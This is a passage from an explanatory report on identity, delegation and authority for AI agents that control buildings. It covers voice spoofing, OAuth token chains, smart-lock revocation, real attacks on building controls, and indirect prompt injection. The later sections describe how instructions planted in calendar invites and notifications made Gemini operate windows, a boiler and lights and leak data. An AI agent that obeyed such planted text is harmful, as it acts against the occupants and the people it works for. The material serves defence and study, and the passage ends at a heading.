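If *s\** and *d\** are the true speaker and addressee, the right decision is *a\** = *P*(*s\**, *d\**, *u*, *c*). A security failure occurs when the system permits something (*â* = 1) that it would have refused if it had correctly identified the speaker and the addressee (*a\** = 0).

This definition treats the policy as correct. So if the system recognises the dismissed manager's voice and lets them in because the access list is outdated, that does not count as a failure.

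**Bystanders.** A lobby microphone picks up everybody within range. If two people complain to each other that somebody ought to unlock the side door, a poorly designed system could treat this as a request. Wang and colleagues describe tests of whether audio models can follow the intended speaker and protect what bystanders say. One of these, VoxPrivacy, found that models made wrong decisions about what to disclose to which speaker. Developers can train models to ignore bystanders, or add a detector that separates speech meant for the device from background conversation. These methods help establish that somebody was talking to the agent, but they don't identify the speaker or determine what that person may ask for.

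A television or a phone on loudspeaker can carry a command from someone outside the room. Earlier studies of voice assistants, cited in the survey, found that speech from a distance could trigger services and devices when the system had weak checks on who was present and what they could control. Many household assistants rely on walls to keep strangers away from the microphone, but an intercom's microphone is on the street. Researchers have also sent commands to microphones by ultrasound and by light, which people nearby cannot hear. Some defences compare the signal at several microphones or look for traces left when a microphone converts ultrasound or light into an audio signal. These defences depend on the hardware and may miss methods their designers did not anticipate.

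A recording contains the manager's real voice, so a system that only compares voices has no basis for rejecting it. Asking the speaker to repeat a random phrase defeats most old recordings. Some systems also look for physical signs of a live speaker, though these checks can require special hardware or an earlier sample of the person's voice.

**Synthetic speech.** Speech synthesis can produce a chosen person's voice from text, and voice conversion can turn one speaker's voice into another's. Both can produce words the manager never said, so asking for a random phrase offers much less protection. Some researchers propose marking synthetic speech so other systems can detect it. This helps when the impostor's software adds the mark, but a careful impostor would choose software that doesn't.

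Researchers have mostly studied these problems separately. According to a survey by Wang and colleagues, few defences check whether a speaker has permission for a particular action, and few tests follow a spoken request through to its physical effect. They also warn that systems running partly on a local device and partly in the cloud may send requests along a different path, with different rules, when the connection fails. A building that checks voices only in the cloud could lose that check during an internet outage while its locks continue to work.

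Voice alone is probably enough to authorize warming a meeting room by a degree. Before unlocking an outside door, the agent should also ask for evidence that doesn't depend on sound.

### A thousand requests to unlock a door

In an example with invented figures, an agent receives 1,000 spoken requests to unlock doors, 990 from genuine speakers and 10 from impostors. Its voice check accepts 98% of the genuine speakers and 2% of the impostors. If the impostors use cloned voices, it accepts half of them.

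| | Impostors using their own voices | Impostors using cloned voices |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine people refused | About 20 | About 20 |
| Impostors refused | About 10 | 5 |
| Impostors let in | 0.2 | 5 |
| Correct decisions | 98.0% | 97.5% |

The system refuses 2% of the 990 genuine speakers, or about 20. It also lets in 2% of the 10 impostors, which averages one impostor for every 5,000 requests. When impostors use cloned voices, it lets in one for every 200 requests.

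The number of impostors who get in has risen 25-fold, but overall accuracy has fallen by only half a percentage point. Accuracy mostly measures how the system treats genuine people, because they make nearly all the requests. A supplier could truthfully advertise accuracy of about 98% in either case.

A published rate for accepting impostors is more useful, but it applies only to the kind of impostor tested. If the testers used other people speaking in their own voices, a 2% rate does not predict how often the system will accept cloned voices. Error rates for voice checks at a door also depend on the microphone, the background noise and how strict the system is, so there is no single current figure. Wang and colleagues report that the success of attacks played through the air varies greatly with the physical setting, which makes studies difficult to compare. They recommend testing the complete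 system as installed, including the mode it falls back to when the connection fails. A landlord should therefore ask a supplier who the impostors were, what equipment they used and how many attempts they had.

An impostor's chance of getting in rises with the number of attempts allowed. If a cloned voice passes half the time and each attempt is independent, an impostor allowed three attempts gets in with a probability of 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a bad clone will probably fail repeatedly, but limiting retries is still worthwhile. A stricter check would also stop more impostors, but it would refuse more genuine people. Those refusals may not be spread evenly, and someone with a hoarse voice could be refused every day for a week.

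In the first version, about two thirds of the people refused are genuine, and with cloned voices the share rises to four fifths. A failed voice check is therefore weak evidence of a break-in. The agent should usually offer another way to prove identity, such as a code or a call to the manager.

### Scopes, expiry times and OAuth

A heating engineer does not need to be on the landlord's staff list if he can prove that someone with authority sent him. That person has delegated part of their authority to him. People can also delegate authority to programs, and software commonly handles delegation with OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets one service use another on a person's behalf.

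*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* gives the example of an online calendar that needs a traveller's itinerary from an airline. In the usual OAuth process, the calendar sends the traveller to the airline's own login page, where the traveller logs in and agrees to let the calendar read the itinerary. The airline then issues a token to the calendar, which presents it each time it needs the information, without involving the traveller again. The calendar never receives the traveller's password. The token has a scope, which is the list of things it allows, and usually an expiry time. This one might allow the calendar to read the itinerary for a month, but not to cancel the flight.

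Many tokens work for anybody who holds them. NIST warns that people leave these "bearer tokens" unprotected in configuration files and logs, where others may find them. A short expiry limits the damage, and HearthNet, a research system for homes, uses short-lived permits. Another protection, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, ties the token to the rightful holder's secret key, so a thief can't use the token without that key.

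OAuth's designers had ordinary services in mind, so *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* proposes extending it and OpenID Connect, a related standard for logging in. The extended system would use three tokens:

- A user token identifies the person.
- An agent token identifies the AI agent, and can also describe its abilities and limitations.
- A delegation token refers to the other two and states what the agent may do for that person and until when. The person signs it.

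A service that receives all three can check that it is dealing with an AI agent, find out whom the agent represents, and confirm that this person permitted the action. The delegation token can also include an address where the service can check whether the person has since withdrawn permission, and another where it can record what the agent did.

Most people would rather write "let the heating firm into the boiler room this evening" than fill in a table of permissions. The paper suggests that a language model should turn the sentence into a formal rule, which the person reviews and corrects before ordinary software enforces it. According to the paper, plain language is too imprecise to control access by itself, since a phrase such as "private emails" can mean different things in different contexts. This division of work is sensible, but the paper does not test the design, so it leaves open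 how accurately models would translate such sentences. The review also offers no protection if the person doesn't notice that "this evening" has become "every evening".

### From the landlord to the contractor's AI agent

Authority may shrink as it passes along a chain, but it may never grow. If *A*ₙ is the set of actions open to the *n*th holder, then *A*ₙ₊₁ ⊆ *A*ₙ, which means that each holder can pass on all or part of what they have but nothing more. Each grant must also end no later than the one it came from. For the boiler repair in the invented office block, the chain might look like this:

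| Holder | What the holder may do | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Everything that the leases and the law leave to the owner | The sale of the building |
| Facilities manager | Run the shared doors, the boiler room and the heating, and admit contractors | The end of the job |
| Heating contractor | Send one engineer through the side door to the boiler room to repair the boiler | Nine this evening |
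| Contractor's AI agent | Name the engineer and request the side door on arrival | Half past seven this evening |

At two minutes to seven, the contractor's AI agent reports that the engineer has arrived and asks the building's agent to open the side door. The building's software checks that the message came from the contractor's agent, that the contractor gave that agent this task, that the manager approved the visit, and that the manager still works for the landlord. It then checks that every permission in the chain covers this door at this time. Somebody must still confirm that the man outside is the named engineer, for example with a single-use code that the contractor has sent to the engineer's phone.

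If the contractor's agent asks for access to a tenant's office because a pipe runs through it, the request should fail, since the contractor never had that access and could not pass it on. If the engineer arrives late, at eight, the agent's permission has expired but the contractor's has not, so the contractor can issue the agent a new one that lasts until nine. After nine, only the manager or the landlord can extend the visit.

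The manager should also decide whether the contractor may delegate. Permission to enter a boiler room does not automatically include permission to send a subcontractor, or to let software choose who comes. Unless the grant allows delegation, the building's software should treat the permission as non-transferable.

Existing standards provide only part of what is needed to prove who is speaking and on whose behalf. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for AI agents, concludes that when one agent delegates to a second and the second to a third, no production-ready standard lets every service trace the chain back to the original person. The review adds that if developers use ordinary OAuth without changes, the agent either reuses its user's token and appears to be that person, or receives an unchanging key with broad permissions. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya,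 2025) proposes a way to represent and check delegation chains, and NIST mentions work on "transaction tokens" that would narrow permissions at each step.

Until services widely support something like this, a landlord could simplify the problem by issuing every token itself. If the contractor wants its AI agent to handle the visit, the contractor would ask the landlord's system for a second, narrower token instead of making one. The building would then have to recognise only the landlord's tokens. The landlord would still depend on the contractor to identify its agent honestly and keep the token safe.

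### NIST's work on agent identity

Much of the official American work on these questions comes from the concept paper that Booth and colleagues published in February 2026. They asked how an agent could prove its authority, and how organisations should handle actions "on behalf of" somebody else, issue and revoke an agent's keys, and link an agent's identity to the person who approves its actions. They also asked how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. This last question is perhaps easier for a building's agent than for an office assistant, because the list of doors and valves is finite.

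The proposed project focuses on agents inside organisations, where the organisation has more control over them. Its example uses are office work, security analysis and software development. It will initially exclude external agents from untrusted sources, so it may not help a landlord whose building receives a message from an unfamiliar contractor's agent.

The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. *Back to the Future* drew on those comments, and Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that the guidelines are for federal agencies and cloud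 providers and cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens.

The project is still at an early stage. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has released a summary of the comments, opened an online resource hub and begun accepting feedback continuously, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the page now uses in place of AI. A draft project description is still to come, and the practical guide that the concept paper describes as the eventual result will take longer.

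### Taking authority back

Revocation, or withdrawing authority, is simple when one computer checks every request. The landlord removes the contractor from the list, and the contractor's next request fails. Revocation is much harder when a lock checks requests itself, using a list it received some time ago.

Four of the five locks that Ho and colleagues studied in 2016 had no direct internet connection and relied on their users' phones to relay messages. When an owner cancelled a guest's access to one of these, the Danalock, the company's server sent the cancellation to the guest's phone, which had to deliver it to the lock. If the guest's phone was offline, the guest kept access, even after other people had used the lock with phones that were online, because the server did not send the cancellation through those phones. The owner's app still showed that the cancellation had succeeded. The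 lock also relied on phones to report each entry, so the owner might never see a record of the guest's visits.

The fifth lock, Lockitron, connected directly to its maker's server, which checked every request. A guest lost access as soon as the owner cancelled it, but a server failure could lock out the residents. Ho and colleagues connect this trade-off to the CAP theorem. According to the theorem, when parts of a networked system lose contact, the system must either keep working with information that may be out of date or stop until contact returns.

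The researchers proposed a compromise. The server would number and sign every new access list, and any user's phone could deliver the latest one to the lock. The signature would prevent anyone from altering the list, and the number would prevent them from substituting an old one. A former guest would then keep access only until the next honest user with an internet connection arrived. That might take a few hours in a family home, but it could take a weekend at the side door of an office block.

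*Perils and Mitigation of Security Risks of Cooperation in Mobile-as-a-Gateway IoT* (Zhou, Guan and colleagues, 2022) examined ten devices, most of them locks, that used phones to connect to their online services, and found serious flaws in all ten. With some, a temporary user could keep access permanently, even after the device had received the cancellation. The online service kept detailed records of people, their roles and who had invited whom, but the device kept only a credential and a few facts about it. Each manufacturer had its own way of converting the service's records into the device's, and these conversions lost important information, including people's identities. Some locks also held entry codes that they did not share with the online service, so deleting a person's account would not necessarily delete a code they knew.

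Three of the ten devices allowed only administrators to use them offline, so fewer people could exploit an outdated list. Seven manufacturers acknowledged the researchers' reports, and four had fixed their products by the time the paper appeared. Zhou and colleagues also designed a protocol for keeping the lock and the online service in agreement without trusting the phone between them. Giving every lock its own Wi-Fi would remove the phone from the process, but the paper cites a measurement that Wi-Fi uses seven times as much power as Bluetooth, which matters for a battery-powered lock. A lock with Wi-Fi would also still need a rule for what to do when the connection fails.

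An expiry time works even when a cancellation cannot get through. A lock with an accurate clock can reject the engineer's permit after nine o'clock without contacting any other system. But short permits need frequent renewal, and an outage when renewal is due could shut out somebody who should be allowed in. A two-hour permit causes little trouble for a contractor's single visit. Tenants need longer ones, and the fire service needs a way in that does not depend on the network.

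When someone's authority is cancelled, the software must also decide which of the permissions they gave to others remain valid. If the landlord dismisses the facilities manager this afternoon, a boiler repair that the manager arranged for the landlord should probably still go ahead this evening, but an access link that the manager created for a friend should stop working immediately. The software can distinguish the two only if it recorded on whose behalf the manager granted each permission.

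An AI agent that handles a cancellation should then check for anything that could still grant access, such as tokens, entry codes, unlock schedules and the locks' own lists. It should report the cancellation as complete only when each lock has confirmed the change. Until then, it should tell the landlord which doors the former manager may still be able to open, so that somebody can deal with those doors in person.

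## What attacks on building systems show about authority

Outsiders have broken into real building systems many times since 2013. In most well-documented cases, the equipment never checked who sent a command, or one login gave access to far too much. No AI agent was running any of these systems, but an embedded agent would control the same kinds of equipment. The public record is probably incomplete. HSToday reports that American officials have repeatedly acknowledged that victims are reluctant to disclose attacks, partly because they fear legal liability.

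### Devices that nobody had claimed

In October 2021, a German engineering firm lost contact with the light switches, motion detectors and shutter controllers it had installed in a client's office building. Outsiders had erased about three quarters of the several hundred devices and locked them with a password, so the firm could not reprogram them without it. For several weeks, people had to switch the lights on and off at the central circuit breakers. Dark Reading's *Lights Out* (2021) gives a detailed account based on interviews with Limes Security, which the firm called in to help.

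The building used KNX, an open standard common in Europe that lets devices from different makers work together. Many KNX devices have an optional password, called the BCU key, that prevents anyone without it from reprogramming them. Nobody had set one in this building. A device without a key accepts the first one sent by anyone who can reach it, and afterwards only someone with that key can reprogram the device. The outsiders reached the network through a connection left open to the internet.

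The owner had authority over the devices the whole time, but the devices had no record of it. If no owner has claimed control, the first person to reach the devices can take it. The password then worked as designed, keeping everyone else out, including the people who had installed the system.

The manufacturers could not help either. The KNX Association, which maintains the standard, said on its support page that outsiders cannot reset a forgotten key, because that would make the protection meaningless, but that manufacturers know how to do it. According to Peter Panholzer of Limes, most manufacturers do not know how. His team eventually recovered the key from a few devices that the firm had sent. The attackers had used the same key on every device, so the building was working again within half an hour. Recovery would have been much harder if each device had had a different key. ABB, which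 makes KNX equipment, tells customers in its notice *Setting the BCU key by a Cyber Attack* that they must replace any device whose key they have lost.

The attackers left no ransom note, and the system kept no logs, so Limes could not establish who they were or what they wanted.

In December 2021, a second European firm contacted Limes after a similar lockout. The victims believed that the attackers had come in through a temporary network gateway that builders had installed during construction. Nobody had remembered to remove it when the building changed hands. By November 2022, the attackers had hit at least 20 buildings, according to Ampere News' *Cyber crooks are hacking the lights and heating* (2022).

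The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory, *KNX Protocol* (2023), on devices of any version that use this password system and have no key set. CISA warns that someone with physical access can lock such a device even if it has no network connection. It also passes on the KNX Association's advice to set a key in every project, including finished ones, and to give the key to the building's owner with the other project documents.

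Handing the key over to the owner is as important as setting it. If only the installer has it, the installer still controls the building after the contract ends, and the owner may not find out until another firm tries to change something. A key that nobody writes down is also a problem, because losing it has much the same effect as an attack.

On 15 July 2026, CISA added the weakness to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Federal agencies had until 29 July to deal with it (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds KNX Association KNX Protocol Connection Authorization Option 1*). There is no software patch, because the weakness is in the standard. A listing shows that somebody has exploited a weakness but not when, and CISA already had reports of exploitation in 2023. Inside Lighting's *U.S. Issues Cybersecurity Warning for Building Automation Protocol* (2026)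 therefore goes too far in treating the listing as confirmation that the attacks never stopped.

Inside Lighting cites scans that still find more than 16,000 potentially vulnerable KNX systems on the internet, concentrated in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. *Vulnerability in KNX Standard for Residential and Commercial Building Automation* (Keuper, 2019) reported 17,444 exposed buildings seven years earlier. The scans may have used different methods, so the small drop doesn't mean much, but years of warnings have evidently not solved the problem.

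One reason is that nobody is clearly responsible for securing these systems. In the talk *House of Br1cks*, Eberstaller, one of the Limes investigators, points out that the precautions are obvious to security experts, but electricians set these systems up. The KNX Association told Dark Reading that it had repeatedly warned against leaving connections open. The electrician may assume the owner's IT staff will secure the system, while the IT staff may not know it exists.

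### Controllers that accepted false commands

In January 2024, more than 600 apartment buildings in Lviv, Ukraine, lost heating for almost two days in freezing weather. The security company Dragos published an analysis that July, using details from a Ukrainian government cybersecurity centre, and named the malicious software FrostyGoop. The attackers had reached the network of a district heating company and sent false commands to its controllers, which used Modbus, a protocol from 1979 that has no way to check who sent a command.

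According to Dragos, the attackers made a heating supplier's controllers report inaccurate measurements, which caused the heating system serving hundreds of buildings to run incorrectly. They did not try to destroy the controllers. The supplier had not adequately separated the controllers from the rest of its network, so anyone who got into another part of the network could send them commands. In effect, the supplier treated access to its network as proof of authority.

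In a similar incident on 11 October 2026, attackers remotely triggered the defrost function of refrigerators at hundreds of French supermarkets (Martin, *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*, 2026). Temperatures reached 50°C for six hours, according to Claroty's *Managing KNX Risks in Retail BMS* (2026). The Paris prosecutor's office later counted about 700 victims.

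A second wave on 2 November affected more than 100 stores in several countries, according to *Over 100 European Stores Hit as Supermarket Fridge Attacks Return* (Kovacs, 2026). A store manager in Sweden described hot air blowing into the freezers while staff could not change the temperature (Martin, 2026, *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe*). The manager clearly had authority over the freezers and was standing next to them, but had no working way to control them.

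It is not yet clear which check failed. Danfoss, the Danish maker of many of the controllers, said most of the affected ones in France were older models that no longer received security updates or newer ones with outdated software. Researchers had previously shown that flaws in one model could let an outsider turn off the cooling while the controller kept reporting normal temperatures. *France* (Poireault, 2026) describes flaws of this kind as a plausible way in, but Danfoss had not confirmed that the attackers used them. Belgium's cybersecurity agency did not know whether the attackers in the second wave had used AI.

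The owners responded quickly but fairly crudely. Poireault reports that the number of Danfoss control panels visible on the internet in France fell from 1,825 to 537 in three days. The share running patched software did not grow, which suggests that operators mostly disconnected the panels instead of updating them. The researchers who counted the panels thought disconnecting them was probably the best choice.

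Disconnecting a controller doesn't undo what an intruder has changed. CERT-FR's *Incident de sécurité ciblant les Danfoss série AK-SM et AK-SC* (2026), an alert from the French government's computer emergency team, therefore told owners who suspected a break-in to restore the factory settings, replace passwords and other secrets, and check every existing account. Otherwise, an attacker who had created an account could use it to log back in and appear to be a legitimate user.

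### Logins that opened too much

The 2013 breach of the American retailer Target is probably the most famous break-in to involve a heating contractor, and people often get it wrong. In November and December, intruders stole the details of about 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million people. They started with a login stolen from Fazio Mechanical Services, a Pennsylvania refrigeration and heating contractor.

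The thieves used a supplier's office account, and there is no good evidence that they accessed Target's heating controls. The supplier, Fazio, said publicly that its connection was only for electronic billing, submitting contracts and managing projects, and that it did not remotely monitor or control Target's heating, cooling or refrigeration. But many people concluded that the attackers came in through the heating controls, and HSToday presents the case as an early example of criminals using operational equipment to get into a company's computers.

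Target had delegated a small part of its authority to Fazio, but in practice Fazio's login gave access to much more. A US Senate committee's staff report of March 2014, which relied largely on published accounts, concluded that Target appeared to have failed to isolate its most sensitive systems. Target might have struggled to tell a thief from Fazio's accounts clerk, since both would have had the right password. But a heating contractor's billing account should not have had access to the tills, whoever was using it. In 2017 Target agreed to pay $18.5 million to settle claims by 47 states and the District of Columbia.

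A supplier's login can also give access to too much. Verkada sells security cameras and door systems that its customers manage over the internet. In March 2021, intruders found an administrator credential on a server that Verkada's support staff used. With it, they could view video from cameras in hospitals, schools and jails without any of those customers' passwords.

Verkada's own investigation found that the intruders had obtained video or images from the cameras of 97 customers. News reports often said that they had accessed 150,000 cameras, but that figure is better understood as the number they could have accessed. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission required Verkada to set up a proper security programme. The company also agreed to pay $2.95 million for breaking the rules on marketing emails, although the payment is usually described as a penalty for the breach.

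Verkada's system checked for a credential, and the credential was genuine, but it didn't check whether the customer had asked for help. If support staff need to look through a hospital's camera, the hospital could approve access to that camera for an hour. A stolen support credential would then give no access by itself. Requiring approval would slow some repairs, and a customer whose system had failed completely might be unable to approve anything, so a supplier would still need an emergency procedure. The supplier could at least notify the customer each time somebody used it.

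In May 2013, Billy Rios and Terry McCorkle, researchers at the security company Cylance, reported that they had reached the building management system of a Google office in Sydney over the internet. The software lacked security updates, and they had obtained an administrator's password. They could see floor plans and a control panel with buttons for alarms and schedules.

Two researchers with no connection to a Google building got into its control system with a password, which the system accepted as proof of authority. They left the controls alone because they were worried about breaking something, so they never demonstrated how much of the building they could operate. Google disconnected the system from the internet after they reported the problem.

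### Heating lost without a false command

In the autumn of 2016, the heating failed in two apartment buildings in Lappeenranta, in eastern Finland. Dark Reading lists this among the few building attacks that had made headlines by 2021 and describes it as a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers flood a system with traffic. According to Valtia, the company that looked after the buildings, the overload made the controllers restart repeatedly. They could not run the heating while restarting.

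Nobody needed to send a command to switch off the heat, although some retellings say hackers did. Whoever caused the traffic may not have known that it was reaching a heating system. The disruption lasted from late October until 3 November, but residents may have had heat for part of that time. Valtia restored normal service by limiting the traffic that could reach the controllers.

Checking identity would not have solved this, because the system was not acting on anyone's commands. The controllers needed a way to keep the heat on when they could no longer be controlled from outside.

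### What secure protocols add

*Security Analysis of the KNXnet/IP Secure Protocol* (Gützkow, 2022) explains that ordinary KNX traffic over a computer network is neither encrypted nor authenticated. KNX Secure, released in 2015, adds both protections. Each protected message carries a counter and a short code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. A device with the same key can therefore reject forged or altered messages and copies of old ones.

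In BACnet/SC, the secure version of BACnet, each device has a certificate issued by somebody responsible for the building's network. The device presents this certificate when it connects to a central hub over an encrypted link, and the hub rejects any device without a valid one. An intruder who plugs a laptop into a network port in the lobby can therefore no longer send commands just by being on the network.

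Because both systems check equipment and not people, they would have helped in only some of the incidents above:

| Incident | What the system accepted | Would a secure protocol have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| KNX lockouts | A new password from whoever sent one first | Yes, if it protected every route to the devices |
| Lviv | Commands from a machine on the network | Probably, unless the attackers controlled an approved machine |
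| Supermarkets | Commands by a route that nobody has confirmed | Unclear |
| Target | A contractor's stolen login | No |
| Verkada | A genuine administrator credential | No |
| Google's Sydney office | An administrator's password | No, because the management software would have passed on the commands |
| Lappeenranta | More traffic than the controllers could handle | Not much, since rejecting messages also takes work |

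Adoption of KNX Secure has been slow, even though it is more than ten years old. Claroty, which sells security products for such systems, notes that it is optional and that existing installations don't get it automatically. Many older devices cannot run it, so the owner might have to replace working equipment behind walls and ceilings to prevent an attack that most buildings have never had. Some owners will secure the new devices and connect them to the old ones through a gateway, which leaves the old devices as exposed as before.

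Secure devices also need more maintenance after installation. Marek, Oberli and colleagues (2025), in *A test environment for evaluating the cybersecurity of building automation*, point out that somebody must manage certificates, software updates and settings for as long as the system is in use. Yet buildings usually acquire these systems as a by-product of facilities management, and IT staff are rarely involved in setting them up. If nobody renews a device's certificate, the device could lose contact with the hub when the certificate expires. A facilities manager who has experienced this may well prefer the old protocol, which did not cause accidental lockouts.

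A secure protocol cannot make up for an insecure device. Marek and colleagues built a test installation in Switzerland with 27 BACnet devices and invited security experts to attack it in February 2025. Among other flaws, the experts found passwords and cryptographic keys that manufacturers had written permanently into the software. A key is hard to keep secret when every copy of a product contains it. The researchers told the manufacturers about the flaws, but the fixes were unfinished when the paper appeared.

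### From controllers to AI agents

An embedded agent does not protect equipment that also accepts commands from elsewhere. In the office block, the agent might refuse to open the side door for a burglar at the intercom, but if the door controller is exposed to the internet and carries out any well-formed command, an accomplice can open the door without contacting the agent. The landlord should therefore configure the controllers to accept commands only from the agent's software and a few other approved systems, and put them on a network that outsiders cannot reach.

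The KNX lockouts show why installation is a risky time. A new agent might treat the first person to connect as its owner, as many household devices do. In an office block, that person could be an electrician, a tenant or somebody in the car park. The agent should have no power over doors or alarms until the landlord has claimed it, preferably with a code that comes with the purchase and a step that someone must perform inside the building. When the builders leave, the landlord should also cancel their accounts and remove their gateways, since an intruder can use a forgotten one years later.

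Verkada's experience matters for any company that runs agents in many buildings. If the company's support staff use one credential for every building, a thief who steals it could unlock doors in several cities. An agent's good judgment about visitors would not stop the thief, who could change the agent's settings or bypass it. Each building should have separate credentials, and the landlord should be able to see when the company uses them.

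Unlike the KNX switches and refrigeration controllers in these incidents, however, an agent could notice that a request is unusual, such as one to erase most of the devices in an office block or defrost all of a supermarket's freezers at once. It could then look for a work order and call the facilities manager before doing anything. It could also keep the records that Limes lacked, including who asked, what they said and what the agent checked.

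The agent's judgment depends on the information it receives. If a controller has stopped cooling but still reports normal temperatures, an agent that reads only those reports has no reason to suspect a problem. A separate thermometer whose readings don't pass through that controller would give the agent a chance to notice.

Unlike the older devices, an agent can also be persuaded. Once the attackers had set a BCU key, no explanation from the engineering firm could make the switches accept a different one. A burglar's false story about a burst pipe would have failed too. An agent that considers reasons can help an engineer who has forgotten a code, but a liar can also give it reasons, and can try a better story if the first one fails. The attackers in Lviv needed to understand industrial controllers, whereas someone trying to deceive an agent may only need to write a convincing message.

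## Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

Someone can try to deceive a building's agent without contacting it, by leaving a message in a calendar entry, email or work order for the agent to read while it works for somebody else. If the agent treats the message as an order, it follows a stranger's instructions during the facilities manager's authenticated conversation.

### A note on the side door

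Suppose a camera connected to the agent picks up a handwritten note on the side door that reads "unlock the door". The note is evidence that somebody wrote those words and stuck them there, but it doesn't identify the writer and carries no authority of its own. If the facilities manager types the same words in the chat app, that is an instruction, because the manager has authority over that door.

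An instruction gives the agent a reason to act because of who gave it. Information changes what the agent believes, and should affect what it does only through instructions it already has. If the landlord has told the agent to keep the pipes from freezing, a reading of 2°C in the boiler room is a good reason to turn up the heating. The authority to do so comes from the landlord, and the reading only shows that the landlord's instruction now applies.

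A filter that looks only for grammatical commands would catch some harmless sentences and miss some dangerous ones. It would flag "Push bar to open" on a fire exit, which is a command meant for people. It would miss "The engineer needs the boiler room open all night" because that is a statement, yet an agent that simply accepted it might leave a door unlocked until morning.

### Why language models blur the two

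A language model receives everything as one run of text. Many applications have no reliable way to keep instructions separate from data in that text (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*).

Developers label which parts of a model's input came from them, the user or a tool, and train the model to give each a different weight. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command", which gives every instruction an authority level to help the model resolve conflicts. According to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an early 2025 version ranked the platform first, then the developer, the user and general guidelines, and had the model ignore instructions in untrusted data by default. This is the right ranking, but training only makes a model likely to follow it.

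The model also cannot skip the untrusted text, because summarising an email requires understanding it, including any orders it contains. People often want an agent to follow written instructions, such as when a manager asks it to restart the boiler using the procedure in the manual. The model has to work out from the context which written instructions its principals want it to follow, and an attacker can write some of that context.

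### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker enters the text directly, for instance by typing it into the chat app or speaking it at the intercom. In an indirect one, the attacker hides the text in something the agent will read later, such as an email, a document or a calendar invitation. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) makes the same distinction.

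A stranger at the intercom has no permissions, so the building's software can refuse their commands. An indirect injection takes effect while the agent is working for someone who does have permissions, which makes the agent a confused deputy. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends checking every tool call against the authenticated user's authorization. This would stop a tenant's employee from getting the agent to open the boiler room. But if the agent reads an injected instruction to open it while helping the facilities manager, the call would pass the check, because the manager is allowed to open that room.

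### Fourteen attacks on Gemini

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) give the best demonstration in real homes in *Invitation Is All You Need!*. They tested Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. They planted instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. When the user asked an everyday question, such as what meetings were coming up, the assistant read the planted text along with the real entries.

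During the ordinary conversation that followed, Gemini opened an apartment's windows, started its boiler and turned on its lights. In other tests it deleted a calendar event, started a video call that showed the user to the attacker, revealed the user's location, and leaked the titles of meetings and emails. The attacker needed the victim's email address but no special equipment.

The paper lists 14 attack scenarios, but three of them rest on argument or earlier work. Phishing and a self-spreading worm would use abilities that the researchers had demonstrated for other purposes, and another researcher had already shown how to plant disinformation in Gemini's long-term memory. The researchers demonstrated each of the three attacks on home devices separately.

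Google had tried to isolate the assistant's components from one another. One handled the calendar and another the home, each kept its working text private, and only a central model could start them. But the calendar component sent its results, including the planted text, to the central model. An office agent that reads bookings and opens doors would have much the same layout.

To rate the risks, Nassi and colleagues adapted ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They took the impact of an attack to be the worst of its effects on the victim's money, daily life, safety and privacy. For likelihood they averaged six scores from 0 to 3, covering the equipment, expertise, opportunity, prior knowledge, preparation time and user involvement that the attack requires, with 3 the easiest for the attacker. By their description, most of the attacks score:

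(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

Anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". A grid combines likelihood and impact into one rating. Opening the windows was rated critical, and the boiler and the lights were rated high. Ten of the 14 scenarios (71%) were rated high or worse, although the abstract gives 73%.

These ratings are a reasonable measure of how easy the attacks were. They don't show how often anyone would try them, since none of the six scores covers attackers' motives or past incidents. The researchers rated the windows critical for privacy, because somebody could photograph the occupant through them, and rated the danger of burglary one level lower. Most landlords would probably reverse that order for an office block in the evening.

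### What the fixes achieved

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. In June Google described five layers of defence:

- Filters look for malicious instructions in emails and files.
- Added reminders tell the model to stick to the user's task.
- The system removes suspicious links.
- The user must confirm certain risky actions.
- A notice informs the user when a defence has blocked something.

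In a statement printed with the paper, Google said the confirmations also applied to controlling devices. It had rerun the original attacks with many variations and reported that the defences held. It also called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video. The researchers presented the work at the Black Hat security conference that August, Android Authority reported.

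Nassi and colleagues estimated that a good combination of defences would reduce the risk from the windows to medium and from the boiler and lights to low. They assumed that getting past these defences would take an AI expert, a cluster of powerful processors and several months of preparation. The estimate was their judgement of the defences they recommended, not a test of the ones Google installed.

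In August 2025, SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, reported a way around Google's defences. According to SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications*, text planted in phone notifications from apps such as WhatsApp and Slack could again control home devices through Google Home. Google patched the flaw in mid-November by improving its filters, and SafeBreach published the details in June 2026. The Hacker News (2026) adds that the attack worked only on Android and that there is no evidence of anyone using it outside research.

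So Google seems to have closed the routes it knew about, but one of the same researchers found another within about six months of the first report. Google treats this as normal, and in an April 2026 post it described continuously looking for new attacks and improving its defences. A landlord who links the agent to a parcel-delivery service or a tenant's booking system gives outsiders another place to put text, and a filter that works well on email may not work there.

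### Notices in a simulated kitchen

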